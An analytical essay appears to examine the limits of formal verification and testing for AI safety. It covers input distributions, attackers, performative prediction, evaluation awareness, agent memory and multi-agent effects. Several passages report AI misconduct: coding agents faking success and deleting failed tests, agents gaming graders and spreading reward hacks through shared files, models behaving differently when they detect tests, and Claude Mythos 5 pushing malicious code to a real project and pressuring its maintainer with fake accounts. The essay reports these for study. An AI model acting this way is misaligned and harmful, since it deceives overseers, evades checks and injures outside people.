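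The critics focus on W for this reason. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme moves the problem without solving it, since someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why. Jobst Heitzig raised a similar worry on a mailing list after Omohundro (2024) invited questions in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. Heitzig wrote that since all models are somewhat wrong, it is unclear what the apparent guarantee ensures.

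Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* illustrates the gap with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

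Dickson's chatbot example is closer to the email assistant. To prove that a chatbot's replies will never misinform anybody, a modeller would need to know what people will do with them. The user might post a reply online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller does not know whose mind to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

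Ammann replies that a world model need only be a sound overapproximation rather than exact, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but if it is true, an engineer can rely on it. The guarantee may also be a bound on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that some component will overheat. Ammann thinks that Dickson sets up a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates.

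Both sides applied these ideas to machines that synthesize DNA. Dickson had argued that nobody could tell whether a new virus is harmful without simulating a human body for years. By comparison, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann answers that proving a virus cannot infect people would only require showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current abilities. Omohundro proposes a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else.

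Omohundro's machine works like the address filter. S is the claim that the machine makes only sequences on the list, which one can check by comparing strings. W is the claim that those sequences are harmless. W still depends on the biology that Hatfield-Dodds thought would take a thousand years, but the board needs to know it only for sequences that people have already studied. The design is persuasive because people can do a lot of useful work with a fixed list of sequences, whereas a company could do much less with a fixed list of emails.

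Ammann, a leading defender of guarantees, accepts a limit of this kind. The approach suits fields with solid scientific knowledge, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, and Ammann does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Ammann and the critics therefore agree about the rule on confidential information.

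Two of Ammann's more technical replies show why. The first addresses the worry that a clever AI could hide messages in its solutions. If the verifier proves that a solution is both correct and the only correct one, the AI can only give it or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter pointed out that the AI might still send signals through its response time. The method also needs a problem with only one correct answer, and an email almost never has just one correct reply. The second reply concerns guarantees that hold only for a short time. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier need not show that an advanced controller is safe indefinitely, only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. That may work for a power grid, but a backup controller can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

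In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware". He complained that its advocates consider only well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. The complaint is fair, although Hatfield-Dodds admits that different people often make the two arguments. He also said that monitoring a system for surprises, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee is conditional on W, and monitoring is a way to find out whether W has become false. Still, most people will not expect a "guaranteed" result to have a condition, and another commenter, who works on the approach, called the name a misnomer if the approach is only one of several layers of protection.

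### What has changed since early 2025

Omohundro correctly expected AI to make theorem proving powerful and widely available. Ammann's evidence at the time was a rise in the best success rate on miniF2F, a collection of formalized mathematics problems, from 26% to 63% in a year. By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries. The charge of vaporware now looks wrong for ordinary software.

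Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, but he claimed that it would not help enough with modelling and specification until too late. The library proofs do not refute this, because their W describes a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented. *The Singapore Consensus*, which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, noted in 2025 that world models were still hard to build.

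Some newer work keeps W small by proving less. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software that stands between a model and its actions, and these proofs hold however the model behaves. They cover only properties that a programmer can state in terms of the available types of action, their arguments and the state of the system. They can cover the address rule, because "send" is an action that takes a list of recipients, but not the confidentiality rule. The proofs also apply to a mathematical description of the software, not to the running Python program, so they leave out timing and hardware faults. One experiment also showed that a specification can pass every check and still leave the behaviour that matters unmonitored.

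Two theorems from 2026 concern gatekeepers in general. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound verification system of the usual kind has a limit that more computing power would not remove, because individual cases can contain more information than a fixed set of axioms can express. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title.

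Neither theorem implies that a gatekeeper must let anything dangerous through. A gatekeeper can always refuse what it cannot certify, but it will then refuse some safe actions too. The address filter, for example, blocks harmless messages to outsiders along with harmful ones, though a company that wants an assistant only for internal mail loses nothing by this.

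## Inputs and users

The rule about confidential information is hard to prove because it concerns what recipients know. Many other rules concern only the text a model produces, such as a rule that a shop's chatbot must never print a customer's address. For such rules, there is a good argument that deployment doesn't make the system open. The shop knows little about the chatbot's users, but they can affect the network only by sending it text, and the network's developers know exactly which texts it can receive.

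### Counting the possible inputs

A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to a maximum number, so its set of possible inputs is finite. For example, if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the model can read 1,000 at once, there are (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 sequences of full length. Shorter sequences add little to the total, because there are 100,000 times fewer sequences of 999 tokens than of 1,000. Pictures and sound also reach a network as a limited number of digits, so a model that accepts them has more possible inputs, but still finitely many.

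A proof can take the set of inputs, D, to be every sequence the network accepts, so nothing a user types can fall outside it. Geologists never have this advantage, because a rock may contain a kind of crack that nobody thought to include in their model.

Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, writes that exhaustive testing is possible only for functions without memory on finite sets of inputs, such as simple logic circuits. A language model that answers one message at a time, adds numbers in a fixed order and uses no deliberate randomness is also such a function, but with far more possible inputs. If ten billion people had each sent it a message every second since the Big Bang, they would have sent fewer than 10^28 messages, far fewer than the possible inputs. As in chess, the number of possibilities makes claims hard to check but doesn't hide any facts, so it doesn't make the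 set of inputs open in the validation sense.

### Possible inputs and actual inputs

Knowing which inputs are possible is different from knowing which will occur. Let e(x) be the probability that a model gives a bad reply to input x, and let p(x) be the fraction of users' inputs that are x. The overall rate of bad replies is the sum of p(x) × e(x) over every possible x.

If people can recognize a bad reply from the text alone, the weights and the software determine e(x), the probability of a bad reply to input x, but not p(x), the probability that users send x. Suppose one input always gets a bad reply and another never does. The overall rate of bad replies could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how often people send each input, and analyzing the weights would not narrow that range. Treating all inputs as equally likely would not help, because nearly all token sequences are gibberish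 that nobody will send.

| Claim | What it requires about the inputs |
|---|---|
| No reply is longer than 1,000 tokens | Only which inputs are possible |
| Some message makes the chatbot print a customer's address | One such message |
| Fewer than one reply in 10,000 contains a customer's address | How often people send each kind of message, unless the limit holds for every message |
| The new version gives fewer bad replies than the old one | The same, unless the new version is at least as good on every message |
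| Bad replies will be as rare next year as this year | How the messages will change |

The first claim is closed with respect to inputs. The last three are generally open, so step 4 of the argument holds for them even though the set of possible inputs is finite and fully known.

Other fields estimate such rates by sampling. Sifakis gives the example of vaccine testing, where researchers divide the population into classes and sample each class according to its importance. Sifakis thinks this would be difficult, if not impossible, for natural language, because nobody has a theory of which classes of sentence a sample should cover. That seems too pessimistic for estimating rates, since a company that records its chatbot's conversations can sample them at random without such a theory.

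Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and the rest from Transluce, the research organization that published the study. In around 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in around 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

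Figures like these describe the sessions in the sample. Applying them to other users or to next year requires assuming that the inputs will be similar, and users can make that assumption false in several ways.

### New uses and changing circumstances

The overall rate of bad replies can change even if the model and its error rate on each kind of question stay the same. Suppose a chatbot gives bad replies to 0.1% of questions about cooking and 5% of questions about tax. In February, 2% of its questions are about tax and the rest are about cooking, so the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%. In April, as the deadline for tax returns approaches, tax questions rise to 40% of the total, and the overall rate rises to about 2.1%. An estimate from a random sample of February's questions would be too low for April by a factor of about ten.

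Circumstances can also change which replies are bad. If the network gives the same answer to "Is the library open today?" on Saturday and Sunday, the answer may be right on only one of those days. In such cases, as with the disclosure of secrets, e(x) depends on the world as well as on the weights.

Companies may put a model to new uses soon after testing it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, its safety report on that model, on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. The inputs to an always-on agent differ from those to a chatbot that waits for questions, so test results for one may be a poor guide to the other.

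Even tests made from real conversations may not be meant to represent ordinary use. For its main safety benchmarks, OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the results don't reflect p(x), the distribution of inputs in ordinary use.

Another of the company's tests is closer to a sample of real use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence about how the two models compare on OpenAI's work. A hospital or a bank gives its agents different tasks, so the result might differ there.

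### People who search for failures

An attacker looks for inputs where e(x) is high and sends those to the model. An input that would turn up by accident once in a billion years may then arrive every day. The attacker does not need the weights, since the model's replies show which attempts are getting closer.

Developers try to measure resistance to such attacks before release. One of OpenAI's tests uses a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models did worse on the prompts than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed for use against them. The comparison therefore favours the new model, and a fixed set of attacks will become easier for each new model to resist even if attackers improve as fast as the models do. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker not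 used in Astra's training.

Another test uses attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its replies. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a better measure than an average over single attempts because a persistent attacker needs to succeed only once. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

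The difference is large even for a very resistant model. In tests where users tried to override higher-priority instructions, such as those of the company running the service, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 10,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an attack that the model reliably resists achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts.

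Most of OpenAI's attack tests leave out the additional safeguards in its service, so actual users would find attacks harder. But resistance does not always improve with each version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next system card, reports that OpenAI found the new models less resistant to some attacks than their predecessors and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

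Testers often save effort by assuming that if two inputs are alike in every way that matters, they need to test only one. Sifakis points out that this assumption fails for neural networks under attack, because someone can alter an input so slightly that a human judge sees no difference but the network still gets it wrong. Passing a test is therefore little evidence of how the network will handle near copies of the same input when someone has searched for the worst one.

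### People who adapt to the model

People can change the inputs without being hostile. In machine learning, *performative prediction* means prediction that influences what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts it with the usual assumption that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. In the notation above, p(x) becomes p(x; θ), because the inputs depend on the weights θ of the deployed model. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that result from its own deployment.

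Lending is a standard example. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, half of whom own at most three credit cards. Of that half, 2% would fail to repay a loan, compared with 10% of the others. The bank's model approves everyone with at most three cards, so 10 of the 500 borrowers default. The next year's applicants are the same, except that 300 of those with more cards heard about the rule and closed enough accounts to qualify before applying. Closing accounts does not make them more likely to repay. The model now approves 800 people, of whom 10 + 30 = 40 default, so the default rate has risen from 2% to 5% although the model has not changed.

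*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) considers a bank that publishes one set of criteria and uses another. Applicants then change their finances to satisfy a model that does not decide their case. An analyst trying to predict the next year's applicants would have to know both how the model works and what people believe about it.

Users rarely know a model's weights. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes more realistic versions of the theory in which people react only to the model's outputs, so two models with the same outputs for the same inputs produce the same reaction. Users remain outside the closed system in these versions too. Although the outputs depend only on f, how people respond to them depends on the people and isn't stored in the weights.

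It also means old records may mislead developers about a new model. If a chatbot is poor at legal questions, people soon stop asking it any. If its successor answers them well, people may start asking difficult ones. Conversations with the old chatbot would contain few such questions, and the new one could have a higher overall rate of bad replies even though it answers every question better.

In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study how much a developer can learn about future users from existing ones when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true, so the model looks accurate, but future users make them false. They prove limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with real data on job training, where officials use predictions to decide who gets a place. They also find that the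 more a model changes the world, the less its developers can learn from it.

These results are theorems, but any useful limit on the error depends on a limit on how strongly people react, which can only be found by observation. There is also much less evidence about these reactions than about attacks. The lending example is a thought experiment, and the theory was developed for models that make predictions about people, which is only part of what chatbots do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* goes too far in saying that predictions are performative whenever they concern people, since a forecast that nobody sees or uses has no effect on them.

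### Models that recognize tests

Running realistic tests before every release does not avoid these problems if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in the two. Ordinary code in Volkswagen's diesel cars once did this by detecting the conditions of an emissions test and reducing pollution while the test lasted. The same program ran on the road and in the laboratory, but it received different inputs.

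A network with fixed weights can do the same. Its function f is the same in testing and deployment, so recognizing tests is not an objection to step 2. But it does mean that test inputs are not a representative sample of deployment inputs, which does harm when the model's behaviour depends on the difference. Every sample differs from the whole in some way, usually harmlessly. For example, a tester who looked only at messages with an even number of words would probably get the right answer.

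Researchers call the ability to recognize tests *evaluation awareness*, and they have found it in many models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights, from four families and with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers looked for a linear formula that could identify test prompts from a model's internal activity. They found one in every model, with a best score above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that the formula ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a series of versions of one model, the signal was present before the developers trained the model to follow instructions, and became stronger when they did.

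Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes occasions when the model, while taking a web research test, identified the test and decrypted its answers. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect tests.

OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. Forkast, a news site, reports that the safety lab Apollo Research saw signs of it in 41.1% of that model's samples at a high reasoning-effort setting. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports still more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra often recognized tests without saying so, so counting a model's mentions of tests will underestimate how often it recognizes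 them.

Anthropic looked for this silent recognition inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a definite choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Anthropic models. These figures can't be compared with Apollo's because the methods differ. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no information about whether recognizing the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

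To find out whether a model's behaviour depends on what it takes its situation to be, researchers have to change the latter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with a "model organism", a model that researchers use to study one trait in isolation. This one produces a particular marker in its output, and the researchers added different sentences to its instructions. Stating that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and stating that it was not brought the rate close to zero. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate deployed models. The experiment shows that one sentence can control such behaviour, but not how common the behaviour is in ordinary models.

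*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic has released, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 also recognizes tests without being told, tests will make it look more honest than it is. The figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

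A larger comparison found a gap in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose had the largest gaps.

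The two results may be consistent. The line added to Fable 5.2's task mentioned a test, but it also hinted that the test measured conduct and not the final score. By Hsu and Arnesen's account, the hint may have mattered more than the mention of a test. Testers cannot correct for the gap between tests and real use by adjusting every result by the same amount, because tests make some models look better than they are and others worse. OpenAI has started to track the gap by comparing tests with real use, but it cannot do this for a new model until people are using it.

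### Properties that hold for every input

None of this matters if a property holds for every possible input, which is the strength of verification against all environments. If e(x) is 0 for every x, the sum of p(x) × e(x) is 0 whatever p is. New uses, attackers and borrowers who close their accounts can change only p. A network's ability to recognize tests makes no difference either, because the property holds both for inputs that look like tests and for those that don't.

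A weaker proof can also work. If someone proves that the chance of a bad reply is at most 1 in 1,000 for every input, the overall rate cannot exceed 1 in 1,000 for any population of users. However, an attacker who can try thousands of times could still get a bad reply.

The reply succeeds for properties that depend only on the text and hold without exception. Examples are the 1,000-token limit, the rule that every recipient's address belongs to the company's domain, a requirement that each output be in a format another program can read, and a ban on strings from a fixed list. Simple software around the network can enforce all of these.

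Many other safety properties cannot be proved because they are false. If GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override its instructions, then some attempts succeeded, unless the graders made mistakes. One success disproves the claim that no user can override them. Anyone who still claims that the model is safe enough has to say how often such inputs will arrive, which again depends on p(x).

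The reply also doesn't cover usefulness. A shop wants its chatbot to answer most questions correctly too, and whether it does depends on what customers ask.

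## Tools, memory and other agents

Unlike a chatbot, an agent produces much of its own input, because it reads the results of its own commands. Two copies of an agent with the same weights, instructions and user can therefore receive quite different input.

### The loop

At any moment an agent has a history, which consists of its instructions, the user's request and every action and result so far. Two functions describe the next step:

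- action = f(history)
- observation = g(world state, action)

Here f is the whole procedure that turns a history into an action, which may take hundreds of passes through the network. g covers everything between the command and the text that comes back, including files, other programs and any people who respond. The software adds the action and the observation to the history, and the loop repeats. The action may also change the state of the world, so the same command may give a different result next time.

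The weights fix only f. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a database table if nothing uses it. The agent first searches the company's programs for the table's name. If it finds nothing, it deletes the table and reports success. If it finds the name in a script that prints invoices, it leaves the table alone and asks the user about the script. The weights, the request and the first action are the same in both cases, but the agent's next action depends on one line of search results.

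Suppose the invoice script is on a server that the search doesn't cover. The agent gets the same empty result as in the harmless case and deletes a table that the company needs. The two cases have identical histories when the agent chooses its action, so f must return the same action for both. A more careful agent would search further, but it would still have only its search results to act on.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents with a similar mismatch. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the open internet, so its commands could affect real computers.

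The loop does not by itself make a claim open in the validation sense. If someone knows g and the starting state completely, as with two chess programs playing each other, the agent and its surroundings together are as closed as f is. Some claims hold for every possible g. For example, if the software blocks the deletion of a table unless a search has come back empty, a programmer can prove that the agent never deletes a table without an empty search. But the company wants to know that the agent never deletes a table that is in use, which requires assuming that the search covers every program.

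The loop also makes testing harder. If each tool result has only two versions that matter, an agent that makes 20 tool calls has 2^20, or about a million, possible sequences of results. Old records are also less useful for testing agents than for testing chatbots. A company can put last month's questions to a new chatbot, but it can't simply replay last month's sessions to a new agent, because once the new agent takes an action that the old one didn't, the records don't contain the result. The testers must either carry out the action or simulate its result based on a guess about g.

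### Stored memory

An agent that works for a long time produces more text than its network can read at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. Many agents also save notes in files and read them in later sessions. In both cases, part of the network's input is text the network wrote earlier.

Behaviour can therefore change over weeks while the weights stay the same. Suppose an office assistant normally asks a manager before placing an order. One day the manager is in a hurry and tells it to go ahead without approval, so it saves a note that this manager doesn't need to approve orders. Three weeks later it reads the note and places a much larger order without asking. A tester who examined the assistant on its first day, when its memory was empty, would have seen it ask every time.

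Step 2 of the argument still holds, but a claim about what the assistant will do next month depends on the contents of its memory by then, which depend on what people say to it and what it saves.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents that Google DeepMind had set to work on mathematical problems. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true, and the automatic grader accepted the result. The agent saved the trick in its own memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. The platform also put every accepted proof into a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Before long the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

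### Other agents

Other agents are harder to account for than files or search tools because they react. An agent's reply depends on its own weights, instructions, history and memory, so the g of one agent contains the f of another. If a different company runs the other agent, outsiders may not know which model it uses.

A group can also have a property that none of its members shows alone. Suppose two shops sell the same book, and each uses a program to set its price. One program charges 5% more than the competitor because its shop has a good reputation, and the other charges 1% less. Tested against a fixed competitor price of £10, the programs return sensible prices of £10.50 and £9.90. When they respond to each other, each full round multiplies the price by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, so after 100 rounds the £10 book costs about £480.

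Anyone who knows both rules can work out this result, so the pair is closed in the validation sense, but testing one rule alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal it. Language-model agents have no such short rules, so experiments are the main way to find out what a group of them will do.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on coding agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design and planned analysis before collecting the data. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

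Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that recognizes particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why. Honest agents either submitted correct code that failed or explained what was wrong with the test. Agents that cheated passed the test, for instance by writing a program that gave the expected wrong answer for that one input.

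Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that worked for three rounds. Each agent could open a file containing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the code had passed the tests and been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

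This comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the file. Agents saw a cheat because a teammate had cheated on the same problem, so a greater tendency to cheat on certain problems could explain some of the gap. In other experiments, Vaid decided in advance what each agent would see and changed one thing at a time, keeping the weights, the rule against cheating and the tools the same. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

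| Change to what the agents could read | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add one accepted cheat to the file | 44% | 96% |
| Add a line stating that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Remove the sentence explaining how code gets accepted | 96% | 81% |
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Add a note that the test is known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
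| Add an honest agent's report of the fault to the file | 96% | 93% |
| Add an honest agent's warning to the team chat | 64% | 21% |
| Add the cheater's endorsement of the cheat to the team chat | 64% | 63% |

These experiments do isolate the effect of a few lines of text in the model's surroundings. The effect appears in more than one model. With one accepted cheat in the file, gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58% instead of 17%. The table also shows that it is hard to guess which lines will matter, since an honest agent's objection made a large difference in the team chat and almost none in the file.

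Vaid considers two explanations, and both seem to play a part. Agents may treat the label as permission, or they may learn a method from the cheat that they would not have found themselves. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass the test, even though it gives them no permission.

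Vaid found that part of the difference between lone agents and teams came from their instructions, not from having teammates. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. The teams' instructions included an extra sentence telling agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such sentence. Vaid writes that a model which seldom cheated alone changed its behaviour "with unchanged weights and instructions", but that is too strong for the comparison with the original lone agents, whose instructions lacked the extra sentence.

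Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Nobody labelled any code as accepted. When the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

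The 44% and the 2% are weaker evidence of copying than the experiments in the table, because Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours, apart from those next to the planted cheater. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 unplanted agents in its network, so most of the 11% who cheated in the first round cannot have copied it. Vaid found another cause in a separate experiment, where seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, with no cheat in view, raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The spread also depended on the task, as none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

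Rare behaviour matters more in large groups, as it does under repeated attacks. In teams of 256 with an empty file, 2 of 159 agents cheated. At that rate, a tester who tried a few dozen agents one at a time might well see no cheating. But if the agents acted independently, a full team would have about a 96% chance of at least one cheat, which could be enough to spread cheating through a shared file.

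Exposure to a cheat can affect agents beyond the task. Some agents solved a first problem while they could see an accepted cheat, then received a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation. Of these, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 168 agents in each group. In this experiment, stored notes passed on little of the habit, unlike the memory and library of the DeepMind agents, which preserved the trick. Neither case shows what happens over months, and Vaid calls it an open problem whether a cheat in shared memory does lasting damage.

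### The July 2026 incident and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it asked several models to retrieve protected data from simulated company networks. It deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

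In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer never did, and AISI found no real-world harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model had first tried permitted methods and failed, and that mistakes in some of the tests put the intended route to the solution off-limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack along the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these flawed instructions.

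One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, since it had written as much during the run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by changing the model's history. They cut off the record of the run just before the model submitted the malicious code, produced the summary it would have continued from, and edited that summary. They then either let the model carry on, with another program inventing realistic tool results so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

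The edits added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Its behaviour changed substantially only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

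So a false belief about the maintainer cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on conclusions that let it continue with its task. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but real programmers who use such tools have these files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was not real. They acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from the model's own text and that they lack information about the model's training.

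For predicting a model's behavior, the gap between its answers and its actions matters more than the cause of that gap. A question about an attack and the context partway through an attack are different inputs to f, so the outputs may not agree. Asking a model how it would act is therefore a poor substitute for observing it during a task.

The researchers also gave the same edited history to different models. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so the weights clearly matter as well as the surroundings.

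Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a cybersecurity task. The percentages are the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
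| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 attacked often in the replays but almost never in these scenarios. A likely reason is that the replays started with the attack already prepared, whereas in the scenarios a model had to start one itself. Consistent with this, XenoSpectrum reports that in the investigations, recognizing the harm early made attacks less common, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The actions already in an agent's history seem to influence its next one, even if a different model took them.

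The 0% for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than the 0% for Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, like those Mythos 5 met when it tried to open an account. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model held back by obstacles may behave differently without them, so its score partly reflects the obstacles in the test.

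Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that they differ over why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of the scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

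### Traits that hold across settings

Testing a model alone does reveal something about how it will behave with other agents. In Vaid's experiments Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test. It also never attacked in AISI's replays or scenarios, although it may have known that it was being evaluated. Two groups of researchers therefore found the same model reliable on quite different tasks. Mythos 5 had the worst record in both the replays and the scenarios, which also looks like a stable trait.

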